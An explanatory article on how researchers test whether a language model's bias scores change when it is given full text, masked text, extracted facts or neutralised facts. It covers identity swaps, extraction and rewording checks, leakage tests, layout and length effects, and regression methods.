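# Testing whether a language model's bias depends on input format: full text, filtered text, extracted facts and neutralised facts

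## What input format means and why it could change a bias score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now rate news articles, screen job applications, review research papers and grade other models' answers. Sometimes they give lower scores to one group, party, country or author than to another. The *bias score* is the average difference across material meant to be comparable. To find out what causes this difference, researchers can give a model the same material in several versions, each with less of the original language, and see whether the difference shrinks. The *input format* is the version the model receives.

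An invented news item about a mayor looks like this in four formats:

| Input format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full text | Mayor Maria Keller, the Progress Party firebrand, rammed a 4 per cent property-tax rise through a weary council on Tuesday, seven votes to five, claiming that the money would reopen two libraries. Keller's brother-in-law won a city building contract in March. |
| Filtered text | Mayor NAME, the PARTY firebrand, rammed a 4 per cent property-tax rise through a weary council on Tuesday, seven votes to five, claiming that the money would reopen two libraries. NAME's brother-in-law won a city building contract in March. |
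| Extracted facts | The mayor rammed a 4 per cent property-tax rise through the council on Tuesday, seven votes to five. The mayor claims that the money will reopen two libraries. The mayor's brother-in-law won a city building contract in March. |
| Neutralised facts | The council passed the mayor's 4 per cent property-tax rise on Tuesday, seven votes to five. The mayor said that the money would reopen two libraries. The mayor's brother-in-law won a city building contract in March. |

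*Full text* is the unchanged document. *Filtered text* keeps the original prose but masks or deletes chosen parts, such as the name and party in this case, or pronouns, source labels or openly evaluative sentences in other designs. *Extracted facts* replace the prose with a list of short statements that each make sense alone. *Neutralised facts* are the same statements after a person or a model has reworded them to remove judgemental, emotional or group-marked language. The order is mainly for convenience, and a later format need not include every earlier change. For example, a researcher can extract the facts and leave the mayor's name in.

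"Firebrand", "rammed", "weary" and "claiming" are *surface markers*, features of wording or presentation that can change while the stated facts stay the same. Extraction dropped "firebrand" and "weary" but kept "rammed", which is why neutralising is a separate step. Hedges, dialect forms and formality are also surface markers. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewriting test material in an informal style lowered measured social bias by up to 8.33% in one model, LLaMA-2-13B.

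A model may still work out who the mayor is when her name is masked. Anyone in her town would know whose brother-in-law got the contract, and a reader might guess the party from the policy. *Leakage* is information about the group or author that survives in a version meant to hide it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, measured it on 620 invented résumés that all declared the same language skills and differed only in a closing passage on community work and interests. Nine models had to pick the applicant's background from five options or decline to answer. On average, they picked correctly 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right with explicit cues, but with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. Yet when models scored the résumés for a job, the scores of minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts differed by no more than 0.13 points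 on a 100-point scale. A model can evidently infer a background without marking anyone down for it, although the test had little ability to detect discrimination because most of the models shortlisted every candidate.

Input format here, as in the mayor example, means how much of the original language is left. Other research on language models uses "format" to mean layout or the way a question is put. *Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented conflicting evidence as running text, tables, infoboxes or knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), and found that ten models tended to favour text and graphs over tables and infoboxes. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared instructions in markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists, with instructions in plain text, and found that neither was reliably better. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) deals with the format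 of answers to a political questionnaire, which can shift a model's apparent position. An experiment can still change both layout and language at once, for example by turning an article into a bulleted list of facts.

### Slanted words and slanted facts

The last sentence about the mayor is the same in the extracted and neutralised versions. It contains no loaded words, but it may still be the most damaging part of the item.

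*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019), a study that marked slanted passages in 300 news articles, distinguishes lexical bias from informational bias. *Lexical bias* is slant that comes from the choice of words, as when a Fox News report of a debate said Paul Ryan faced "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions". *Informational bias* is slant that comes from the choice of facts. Another Fox article, on Democratic candidates who wanted the government to publish a special counsel's report, mentioned that several of them were also using petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. The wording is plain, but the detail is unflattering because it appears in a story about something else. Fan and colleagues point out that it would be harmless in an article on campaigning.

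Rewording can therefore remove lexical bias but not informational bias. Lexical bias usually sits inside a sentence, so an editor can replace "rammed" with "passed" without changing the meaning. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model finds slanted phrases, rates their severity and suggests neutral replacements. Informational bias depends on the rest of the article and on what other articles report. To remove it from the mayor item, an editor would have to delete the mention of the contract or add context, such as that five firms bid and the brother-in-law's was the cheapest. Either change alters the facts the item reports. Omission is even harder to correct by rewording, because there are no words to edit when the journalist has left a fact out.

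"Neutralised" is therefore a narrow term. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) asked models to rate encyclopedia articles for neutrality, which it defined by requirements on both wording, such as avoiding judgemental language and keeping an even tone, and content, such as presenting all significant viewpoints in proportion. A neutralised list of facts can meet the wording requirements and still fail the content requirements badly.

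Recent work on Hindi political news supports the same view, though less firmly than it first appears. *You Are What You Read* (2026) found that articles with selection, framing or omission bias did not differ from unbiased ones in the variety of their vocabulary; only clickbait did. It concludes that bias in this material is mostly contextual. But an article can be full of loaded words and still have an ordinary range of vocabulary, so the result leaves open how much of the slant came from word choice.

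Quotations are hard to classify as either kind. If the journalist quotes a rival who calls Keller "a disgrace", the rival chose the wording, but the journalist chose to include the remark among the facts reported. A neutral rewrite ("a rival criticised the mayor") removes the insult but still includes the criticism.

### Two meanings of bias

Suppose a model rates articles about mayors for competence on a ten-point scale. Articles about Progress Party mayors average 5.2 and articles about their opponents average 6.0. The model is biased by 0.8 points if bias means any gap between the averages, but the Progress mayors may have governed worse, so we don't yet know whether the gap is unfair.

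The second sense calls for an *identity swap*: change only the group, name or source attached to a text and score it again. Say the Progress articles rise to 5.4 when the researcher relabels them as articles about the opposing party. The original gap then splits exactly in two, where each term is an average score:

observed gap = (Progress articles, own label − Progress articles, opponents' label) + (Progress articles, opponents' label − opponents' articles, own label)

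−0.8 = (5.2 − 5.4) + (5.4 − 6.0) = −0.2 − 0.6

The label accounts for 0.2 points. The other 0.6 comes from the articles and may reflect real differences between the mayors, harsher wording, a less flattering choice of facts, or some mixture of these.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, made this kind of separation on real outputs. They had five models write explanations for people whom a statistical system had turned down for credit, promotion or a place at law school, or assigned to remedial classes. They included the person's group in the prompt, left it out or swapped it. Two of their cases show that a gap can have very different sources.

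In the promotion data, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified whether the most important factor had helped or hurt for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older employees. Relabelling the young employees as older only changed their figure from 34% to 32%. The gap came from the facts of their careers, because the model repeatedly treated one to five years of experience as a drawback when the system had counted it in the employee's favour, and far more of the young employees had experience in that range.

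The law school data gave the opposite result. In 38% of the explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share with a disclaimer fell from 38% to 10%, so the gap came from the label.

Hiring audits usually test for bias by swapping the candidate's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) criticise an earlier audit for using real résumés that differed in education, experience and skills, which made it hard to isolate the effect of race. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, so qualifications could not explain a gap in either direction. They then tested fourteen models on these pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced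 the White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White-coded names, and several favoured Black-coded names, by up to 3.01 points.

Even swapping a person's identity in a text changes its wording too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of the model DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. A simple count of changed answers can therefore reflect the new wording rather than gender. This is less of a problem for a bias score, which has a direction, so random changes tend to cancel out. The same method did find a clear gender bias when Yang and colleagues applied it to guessing occupations from biographies.

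### What the gap should do as language disappears

An identity swap leaves the 0.6-point gap unexplained, and the four formats are most useful for explaining it. If the model relies on surface markers, the gap should shrink as the original wording is removed, perhaps from 0.6 on the full text to 0.4 on the extracted facts and 0.1 on the neutralised ones. If the model relies on content, the gap should stay near 0.6 in all four formats, because every version reports the same votes, taxes and contracts.

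The intermediate formats help identify what causes the bias. If the bias score drops when names and parties are masked, this suggests that the model was responding to those labels. A drop between extracted and neutralised facts suggests that it was responding to loaded words that survived the extraction, such as "rammed".

Neither inference is safe without further conditions. A rewrite can alter more than the wording, and a gap that stays put has rival explanations.

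### Where the answer matters

News rating shows why it matters whether a model reacts to wording or to facts. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to label the political lean and tone of individual articles every day, and Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, examine models as judges of credibility. If such a model reacts mainly to loaded words, an outlet can improve its rating by writing more blandly while choosing the same facts. Asking the model to point to the offending passages has not helped much so far. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, tested six models on news articles in which trained annotators had marked phrases that play on readers' mental shortcuts. The models came close to the level of human agreement on which kinds of phrase an article contained, but reached less than half that level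 on where the phrases were. Changing the text and scoring it again does not require the model to locate the passages.

The wording of a medical note can affect treatment. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on case notes for four conditions, written in neutral and in stigmatising language with the same vital signs and laboratory results. Where a neutral note said the patient "still has 10/10 pain", for example, the stigmatising version described him as "insisting" on his pain. All nine models leaned towards less intensive care after the stigmatising version, and one stigmatising sentence was enough to shift decisions. The patient's race, age and gender had far smaller effects, so a hospital that checked its system only by changing those details would have found little wrong. However, some of the paired phrases also differ in substance, so part of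 the effect may be a response to content. For example, "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" is a weaker statement than "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early".

Authors face the same problem when models grade their papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a model rewrite 504 machine-learning conference submissions in a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to preserve the science. Six models then reviewed both versions. The confident version got the higher score between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident form, and 2.8% only in their cautious form. Rewrites that imitated native and non-native English made no significant difference to the scores. An author who habitually hedges would lose marks with such a reviewer, and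 masking the author's name would not prevent it.

Sometimes, however, the cue is outside the work being graded. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) covers seven biases in models that grade answers, and the tests for four of them add a note to the answer without changing its text. If the grade changes in one of those tests, the obvious remedy is to delete the note, and the answer doesn't need rewording.

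## How the four versions of a text are made and checked

Every version after the full text is an edited one, and editing can accidentally remove a fact, add one, or leave the group's identity visible. The example below applies each step in turn to an invented 78-word news item. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a model rates council leaders as less competent when they belong to a particular party or religion.

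> Greenfield Council, run by the Harbour Party, finally caved in on Monday and closed the crumbling Mill Lane swimming pool. Its leader, Amina Yusuf, insisted that repairs would cost £2.3 million. Critics say she ignored a petition signed by 4,100 residents. The pool, which opened in 1974, lost £310,000 last year, although attendance rose. Yusuf, who broke her Ramadan fast with volunteers there in March, called the decision "heartbreaking" and promised free buses to the pool in Easton.

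### Masking and deleting

Masking should leave everything except the chosen parts of the full text exactly as it was. Here the researcher masks the leader's name, the party and the pronouns:

> Greenfield Council, run by the PARTY, finally caved in on Monday and closed the crumbling Mill Lane swimming pool. Its leader, NAME, insisted that repairs would cost £2.3 million. Critics say NAME ignored a petition signed by 4,100 residents. The pool, which opened in 1974, lost £310,000 last year, although attendance rose. NAME, who broke a Ramadan fast with volunteers there in March, called the decision "heartbreaking" and promised free buses to the pool in Easton.

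A word list or a program that recognises names can mask a text without rewriting any sentences, so masking is the easiest step to audit. It mostly fails by missing identifying words. "Ramadan" is neither a name nor a party, so it stayed in the text, and it suggests the leader's religion. "Greenfield Council" also stayed in, and in a real town it would identify both the leader and the party. The researcher could delete the whole clause about the fast, but that would also remove a small fact in the leader's favour, the visit to the volunteers.

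Deleting whole sentences is even cruder. A rule that removes every openly evaluative sentence would cut the first one, because it contains "caved in" and "crumbling", and the item would no longer report that the pool had closed.

Language models can also do the masking. In *With a Grain of SALT*, Arif, Khan and colleagues (2024) had several models write CVs, career advice and solutions to everyday problems for people of different genders, religions and races. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then removed explicit mentions of the group before comparing the texts. People checked 90 of the cleaned texts and found an identifier in only three. The masking therefore worked well for explicit labels, but a scoring model may detect subtler clues that human checkers miss, like those in Chen and Xiao's résumés.

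### Splitting the text into facts

Extraction can start from the full or the filtered text. The connecting prose goes, and the reported facts should stay. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, published a prompt for this step, which they needed in order to track how facts disappear when language models discuss an issue in a group. They had OpenAI's model GPT-5 extract "atomic facts" under seven rules, which apply to the pool item as follows:

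- Explicit: take only what the text states. The item never mentions what the petition asked for, so "a petition to save the pool" would break the rule.
- Atomic: put one piece of information in each statement. The sentence about the pool's age, losses and attendance becomes three facts.
- Self-contained: replace pronouns and other references, so that "there" becomes "at the Mill Lane pool".
- Faithful: keep the original meaning exactly.
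- Verifiable: make sure that each fact traces back to a specific part of the text.
- Objective: leave out opinion, speculation, rhetoric and emotional language unless the text attributes it to someone. "Heartbreaking" can stay because the leader said it.
- No duplicates: state each fact once, even if the article repeats it.

From the masked item, an extractor (the model or program that makes the list) might produce nine facts:

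1. Greenfield Council closed the crumbling Mill Lane swimming pool on Monday.
2. Greenfield's council leader insisted that repairs to the Mill Lane pool would cost £2.3 million.
3. Critics say that Greenfield's council leader ignored a petition signed by 4,100 residents.
4. The Mill Lane pool opened in 1974.
5. The Mill Lane pool lost £310,000 last year.
6. Attendance at the Mill Lane pool rose last year.
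7. Greenfield's council leader broke a Ramadan fast with volunteers at the Mill Lane pool in March.
8. Greenfield's council leader called the closure of the Mill Lane pool "heartbreaking".
9. Greenfield's council leader promised free buses to the pool in Easton.

The word "although" is gone, and so is the hint that the loss was surprising. The phrase "finally caved in" is also gone; it was loaded, but it also showed that the council had faced pressure. The word "crumbling" remains, although a strict reading of the objectivity rule would have excluded it.

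That rule also makes the extractor do part of the neutralising. If the bias score falls between the full text and the extracted facts, the researcher can't tell whether the list format or the missing adjectives caused the drop. To compare formats, it would be better to drop the rule from the extraction prompt and apply it only when rewording the facts.

In a second prompt, Wan and colleagues give GPT-5 the text and its own list of facts. They ask it to merge facts with similar meanings, delete those unrelated to the main idea, and keep at most 15. It may also add important facts. This suits their purpose but is risky in a bias test, because choosing which facts belong to the main idea is how informational bias arises. GPT-5 could easily delete the evening with the volunteers, for example.

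The atomicity rule has a different problem, which is that splitting has no clear stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a statement about a plastic bag ban in California and New York. It can be split into one statement for each state, but an extractor could keep going until it reached "California exists". They don't count atomicity as a measure of quality.

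Their own method, Claimify, works through a text sentence by sentence. A model first discards unverifiable content, then resolves ambiguities, then splits what is left into facts. If the context can't settle an ambiguity, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even the parts that were clear. In the pool item, the figure of 4,100 signatures could come from the critics or from the journalist. A cautious extractor might therefore drop the sentence, and the extracted facts would no longer mention the leader's only critics.

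Court verdicts are an easier case because the facts are already in one place. A Slovak criminal verdict contains a passage on what the offender did, usually between a phrase such as "is found guilty that" and the word "therefore". Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, set out to extract this passage from 112,864 verdicts, and tested their methods on 400 that law students had annotated. Simple search patterns found a passage in 40.5% of the test verdicts. More flexible patterns, which allowed for stray spaces and used the courts' habit of spacing out the letters of key phrases, found one in 97%. The language model Gemini Flash 2.0, prompted with a definition, examples and the usual opening and closing phrases, found one in 98.75%. Using the patterns first, and the model only where the patterns failed, raised this to 99.5%.

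The flexible patterns matched the students' version of the passage to within 5% of its characters in 89.5% of verdicts, the model in 91.75% and the combination in 92%. The model sometimes ran past the end of the passage or stopped short. It also failed on five verdicts that were too long or triggered a safety filter, probably by mentioning drugs. Such a filter could distort a comparison between groups because it removes one type of case.

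The model didn't copy passages reliably. Of 100 passages that Bendová and colleagues compared with the originals, only 26 were identical, though 71 more were at least 95% the same. To fix this, they found the matching text in the verdict and pasted in the court's own words. The model found no passage in 12% of 200 harder verdicts, mostly because the passage took a form that the prompt had not described.

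Pasting in the original text prevents invented content but preserves the court's language. One example in the prompt describes a mother whose children missed school, and who put them at risk of neglect "by allowing them to lead an idle life". Such a passage is filtered text, and it still needs to be split and reworded.

### Neutral rewording

Neutral rewording starts from the extracted facts and should leave events, numbers and attributions alone. The procedure is the same for a news item, a clinical note or another model's answer. Five of the nine facts about the pool change:

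| Extracted fact | Neutralised fact |
|---|---|
| Greenfield Council closed the crumbling Mill Lane swimming pool on Monday. | Greenfield Council closed the Mill Lane swimming pool on Monday. |
| Greenfield's council leader insisted that repairs to the Mill Lane pool would cost £2.3 million. | Greenfield's council leader said that repairs to the Mill Lane pool would cost £2.3 million. |
| Critics say that Greenfield's council leader ignored a petition signed by 4,100 residents. | Critics say that Greenfield's council leader did not act on a petition signed by 4,100 residents. |
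| Greenfield's council leader broke a Ramadan fast with volunteers at the Mill Lane pool in March. | Greenfield's council leader ate an evening meal with volunteers at the Mill Lane pool in March. |
| Greenfield's council leader called the closure of the Mill Lane pool "heartbreaking". | Greenfield's council leader expressed regret about the closure of the Mill Lane pool. |

Replacing "insisted" with "said" loses almost no meaning, but the other changes matter more. Taking out "crumbling" may remove a fair description of a building that needs £2.3 million of repairs. Saying the leader "did not act on" a petition is a milder charge than saying he or she ignored it, because the leader may have read it carefully and disagreed. "Expressed regret" is so much weaker than "heartbreaking" that the leader now sounds cold.

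Automatic rewording grew out of work on Wikipedia, whose editors must write from a "neutral point of view". Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected about 180,000 pairs of sentences before and after edits that editors had justified by this policy. In a sample of 500, 57.7% of the edits removed slanted framing, as when "pilfered from" became "based on". Another 25.0% changed how believable a claim seemed ("revealing" became "alleging"), 11.7% removed an assumption about a group, such as using "his" for any programmer, and the rest were noise.

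Pryzant and colleagues trained two systems on the simplest cases, in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. One system identified the biased word and then edited it, while the other rewrote the sentence directly. Both reproduced the editor's exact change in about 45% of the test sentences. This figure understates their performance, because a sentence usually has more than one neutral version. In a sample of 50 errors, 42% were edits that differed from the editor's, and four in five of those were still valid. In another 38% of the errors, the system left the sentence unchanged.

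Their ratings of meaning matter more for a bias test. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different), human raters put the change in meaning at 0.76 for the direct system and 1.00 for the two-stage one. The Wikipedia editors' own rewrites scored 1.13, so neutralising seems to change the meaning somewhat even when experts do it. For example, when the researchers selected the word "massacre" for the two-stage system to neutralise, it wrote "incident". It also changed "assassination" to "killing", and both replacements are calmer but leave out part of what happened.

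When GPT-4 neutralises a text, it changes far more words than human editors do. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 200 biased Wikipedia edits under four sets of instructions. Leaving aside common words such as "the", GPT-4 made about 14 word changes per passage, against the editors' four, and it added more than it deleted. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also cut. With the simpler prompting method, an instruction to change only what was necessary raised the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that it caught from 77% to 67%.

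In about 70% of comparisons, 147 American participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editors'. However, sounding neutral is a poor guide to whether a version keeps the original meaning. Where an article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. Either change might improve an encyclopedia, but in a bias test the first adds doubt and the second deletes a claim.

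Newer tools still leave much of the slant in place. *UnBias-Plus* tested two models for its rewriting tool on 175 biased and 175 unbiased news samples, with GPT-4o-mini rating the results. The larger model removed 60.6% of the bias and the smaller one 57.5%, with fabrication rates of 3.6% and 5.3%. The smaller model caught more of the biased words (85% against 71%) but more often rewrote text that needed no changes. If around 40% of the slant survives, a gap that persists on "neutralised" facts may come from leftover wording, so the researcher should measure the remaining slant before attributing the gap to the facts.

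### Checks on facts and leakage

The most basic check is entailment, which means that a fact must be true if the source is true. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, running all four on GPT-4o. They also used GPT-4o to check entailment, and its labels differed from their own on five of 80 sampled facts. Labels from an older model built for this task differed on 12 or 32, depending on its setup.

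Entailment can't reveal what is missing. For that, Metropolitansky and Larson break each source sentence into details, mark each detail as checkable or not, and look for it in the list. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good list keeps both numbers and drops "iconic". The four methods differed enormously:

| Method | Facts that follow from the source | Checkable details kept | Uncheckable details left out |
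|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always entailed by the source text, so a researcher who checked only entailment would have picked it. However, it lost nearly half the checkable details. DnD kept the most checkable details, but it also kept four-fifths of the uncheckable ones, which in a news article would include much of the loaded language.

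A bias test also needs these percentages for each group separately. An extractor that keeps 88% of the details for both parties adds some noise, but one that keeps 92% for one party and 84% for the other, and loses mostly achievements, can by itself create a gap between the parties.

A fact can also follow from the source but mislead on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from an account of a podcast on electric vehicles. Smith may oppose regulation in all other areas. They test for this by adding the missing context and checking whether a fact-checking system changes its verdict. Depending on the extraction method, 78% to 81% of facts passed.

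Human raters can compare whole versions. They should not know which group a text concerns, and they should judge separately whether both versions report the same things and which sounds more neutral. Meaning is harder to judge than neutrality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Pryzant and colleagues' raters reached 0.65 on fluency, 0.51 on bias and only 0.33 on meaning, so each pair of versions needs several raters.

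To test for leakage, the researcher can train a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, to identify the group from the stripped version. It trains on some of the articles and is tested on the rest. All articles about the same event should fall on the same side of the split, or the classifier may recognise the event instead of the group. With two groups of equal size, random guessing is right half the time, and on 200 test articles a score above about 57% is unlikely to be luck. The scoring model should also be tested on guessing the group, since its knowledge is what matters. On the pool item it would probably succeed with the extracted facts, because they include "Ramadan", and have much more trouble with "an evening meal".

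The meaning of a high score depends on the source texts. If they come from an identity swap and differ only in the group, the stripped versions should be indistinguishable, so any success by the classifier means the stripping is faulty. Real articles also differ in content. Harbour Party councils may close more pools, for example, in which case the classifier has found a difference in what happened, and rewording should not remove it. A low score doesn't prove that the stripping removed every clue, because a better classifier might still find one.

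### The rewriting model's own bias

A rewriter can pass all these checks on average and still treat the groups differently. Models differ in what they classify as neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues had three models classify Wikipedia edits as biased or neutral. Half the edits were biased, and the models' accuracy averaged only 58%. Given no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the edits biased, while Mistral-Medium leaned towards calling them neutral and GPT-4 leaned neither way. These are old models, and the test did not measure whether they treated one party's articles more gently than another's. But it does show that the choice of rewriter affects which wording counts as loaded.

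Suppose a rewriter changes "insisted" to "said" for Harbour Party leaders but to "claimed" for their rivals. The scoring model then gives the rivals lower marks on the neutralised facts, and the researcher wrongly attributes the gap to the facts themselves. A rewriter can also hide a real gap by toning down one party's scandals. Extraction errors carry over into the neutralised facts too, because these are rewritten from the list of extracted facts.

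An identity swap *before* the rewriting can detect this. The researcher gives the extractor the pool item twice, once with the Harbour Party's name and once with a rival's, and masks the party in both lists afterwards. Since the articles are otherwise identical, a consistent difference between the lists must come from the extractor. Each version needs several runs, because a model may produce slightly different lists from the same input. Masking the group before extraction reduces the risk, though clues like "Ramadan" can still reveal the group.

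A second extractor, ideally from a different developer, provides a broader check. If the bias score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 with one extractor and stays at 0.6 with the other, the result shows a difference between the extractors and reveals little about the scoring model. Agreement between the two is reassuring but not conclusive, because models trained on similar text may share a slant. A few dozen lists made by hand would help to check for this. Neither extractor should also be the scoring model, which may favour its own phrasing. Arif and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 both to anonymise texts and to judge them, although they found substantial agreement between its choices and human ones.

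### Length, order and layout

Turning prose into a list changes the language, replaces paragraphs with bullets and may reorder the information. It also changes the length. The nine extracted facts about the pool contain 102 words, 24 more than the original, because each has to repeat its subject. A long article would usually get shorter, especially with a limit of 15 facts.

Layout affects which claims models favour even when the facts don't change. Liu and colleagues found that models favoured text and knowledge graphs over tables and infoboxes. They started from 12,000 pairs of contradictory claims, each claim with its own supporting text. GPT-4o-mini converted the texts into the other formats, and a manual check of 5% found the facts unchanged in 98.7% of cases. The researchers removed claims that were already part of the tested model's knowledge and shuffled the order of the evidence.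 In a stricter comparison, the text and its rival format contained the same entries. When models sided with one claim, they chose a table over text 39.8% of the time, a graph 33.6% and an infobox 23.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Tables did better than graphs here but worse in the main experiment, so only the advantage of text over tables and infoboxes looks dependable.

In every structured format, models also preferred evidence with eight entries to evidence with four, and twelve to eight. An article that yields twelve facts might therefore look better supported than one that yields eight. But these models were choosing between two conflicting claims, and the effect could be smaller when a model scores a single text.

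Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, comes closer to scoring. Five models compared answers that had the same content in markdown and in plain prose, with each pair shown in both orders. The style bias is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose, so zero means no preference:

| Judge | Style bias (towards markdown) | Length bias (towards the longer answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
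| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Any gain in readability explains little of the preference for Markdown. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The length figures come from other pairs, in which one answer was a padded version of the other. They show that shortening a text can help it with one judge and hurt it with another. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so researchers should measure these preferences again in the model they are testing.

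If bullets raise every article's rating by the same amount, say half a point, the gap between the groups stays the same, and so does the bias score. But the score is distorted if the change affects the groups unequally, for example because one party's articles are longer and lose more in conversion. It is also distorted if the list pushes all the ratings towards the top of the scale, where there is little room for a gap. The bias score then shrinks, and the researcher may wrongly attribute this to the neutral wording.

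The remedy is to vary wording and layout separately. The researcher needs two extra versions: the original sentences set out as bullets, and the neutralised facts joined into a paragraph. With invented bias scores, the result might look like this:

| | Running prose | Bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Neutral wording | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Comparing the full text with the neutralised list would show the gap falling by 0.4. The table shows that neutral wording lowers the gap by 0.3 in either layout, and the list layout lowers it by 0.1 with either wording. If neutral wording had lowered the gap by 0.3 in prose but not at all in a list, the researcher could not split the drop this way and would have to report the two layouts separately.

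Length needs a separate control. The researcher can cut every detail from the original prose that has no counterpart among the facts, so that both versions contain the same information. If one group has more facts than another, it is safer to drop the surplus at random than to let a model choose the least important. The length of a model's rewrites also needs checking, because in Soumik's data 16 of the 50 answers that a model was supposed to expand came out shorter than the originals. The simplest ways to control for the order of the facts are to keep the source's order or to score several shuffled lists and average the results.

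Finally, the score could change simply because a model has rewritten the text. To test for this, the researcher can have the same model paraphrase the original while keeping every loaded word. If the gap still shrinks, neutral wording was not the cause. The researcher can also put slanted words back into the neutralised facts, and the gap should return if those words produced it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* describes a similar procedure for graded answers, in which a model changes tone, confidence or attribution and is supposed to leave the facts alone. However, one of its changes inserts a plausible academic citation, which is a new claim about the evidence. For the pool item, putting "crumbling" and "insisted" back would be enough.

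## How to compare bias scores across the versions

Suppose a researcher has 200 pairs of news articles. One article in each pair is about a Harbour Party council, and the other is about a rival party's council that took a similar decision. A model rates the competence of each council leader from 0 to 100, once for each version of the article. The bias score for version v is the average gap within pairs:

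B(v) = (1/n) × Σ [Rᵢ(v) − Hᵢ(v)]

Here n is the number of pairs, and Rᵢ(v) and Hᵢ(v) are the ratings of the rival's article and the Harbour Party article in pair i. A positive score means that the model favours the rivals. With invented ratings, the result might look like this:

| Version | Bias score | Drop from the version before |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 8.0 | |
| Filtered text | 7.6 | 0.4 |
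| Extracted facts | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Neutralised facts | 6.9 | 0.2 |

The full-text score equals the neutralised-facts score plus the drop at each step:

B(full) = B(neutralised) + [B(full) − B(filtered)] + [B(filtered) − B(extracted)] + [B(extracted) − B(neutralised)]

8.0 = 6.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2

The middle terms cancel, so this holds for any four numbers, even when a step widens the gap and its "drop" is negative. Because it is only arithmetic, it isn't evidence of what caused a drop.

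The *share retained* is B(neutralised) / B(full), here 6.9 / 8.0, or 86%. It allows comparisons between studies that use different rating scales, but it is misleading when the full-text score is close to zero. A gap that grows from 0.5 to 0.9 points gives a share of 180%, although the change is only 0.4 points. If the gap changes direction, the share is negative. It is therefore best to report the drop in points as well.

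### One regression for all the versions

A comparison of two versions should test the difference between their bias scores, because testing each version separately can mislead. Suppose another study finds a bias of 2.0 points on the full text, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.9, and 1.8 points on the neutralised facts, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.7. Only the full-text bias is statistically significant, but the score fell by just 0.2 points, so it would be wrong to conclude that neutral wording removed the bias. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a tutorial on clinical trials, gives the same warning about drugs that seem to work in one age group and not in another.

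A regression can do this for all the ratings at once. With two versions it is:

rating = β₀ + β₁·group + β₂·format + β₃·(group × format) + u(document) + w(model) + error

Group is 1 for a rival's article and 0 for a Harbour Party article. Format is 1 for the neutralised facts and 0 for the full text. β₁ is the full-text bias, 8.0. β₂ is the change in the Harbour Party's ratings between versions, so it includes any effect that a bulleted layout has on all ratings equally. β₃, the interaction, is the change in the bias, −1.1. Comparing all four versions gives three interactions, −0.4, −0.9 and −1.1, each measured from the full text.

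The terms u and w are random effects for articles and models. They are needed because some articles get high ratings in every version because the leader did well, and some models rate everyone highly. If eight models rate 400 articles in four versions, a regression without u and w would treat the 12,800 ratings as independent, even though they come from only 400 articles and eight models. In the statistical language R, the formula is `rating ~ group * format + (1 | document) + (1 | model)`. This lets some models give higher ratings overall than others but assumes that all models are equally biased. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends letting such effects vary too where the design allows, unless the software then fails to find a solution.

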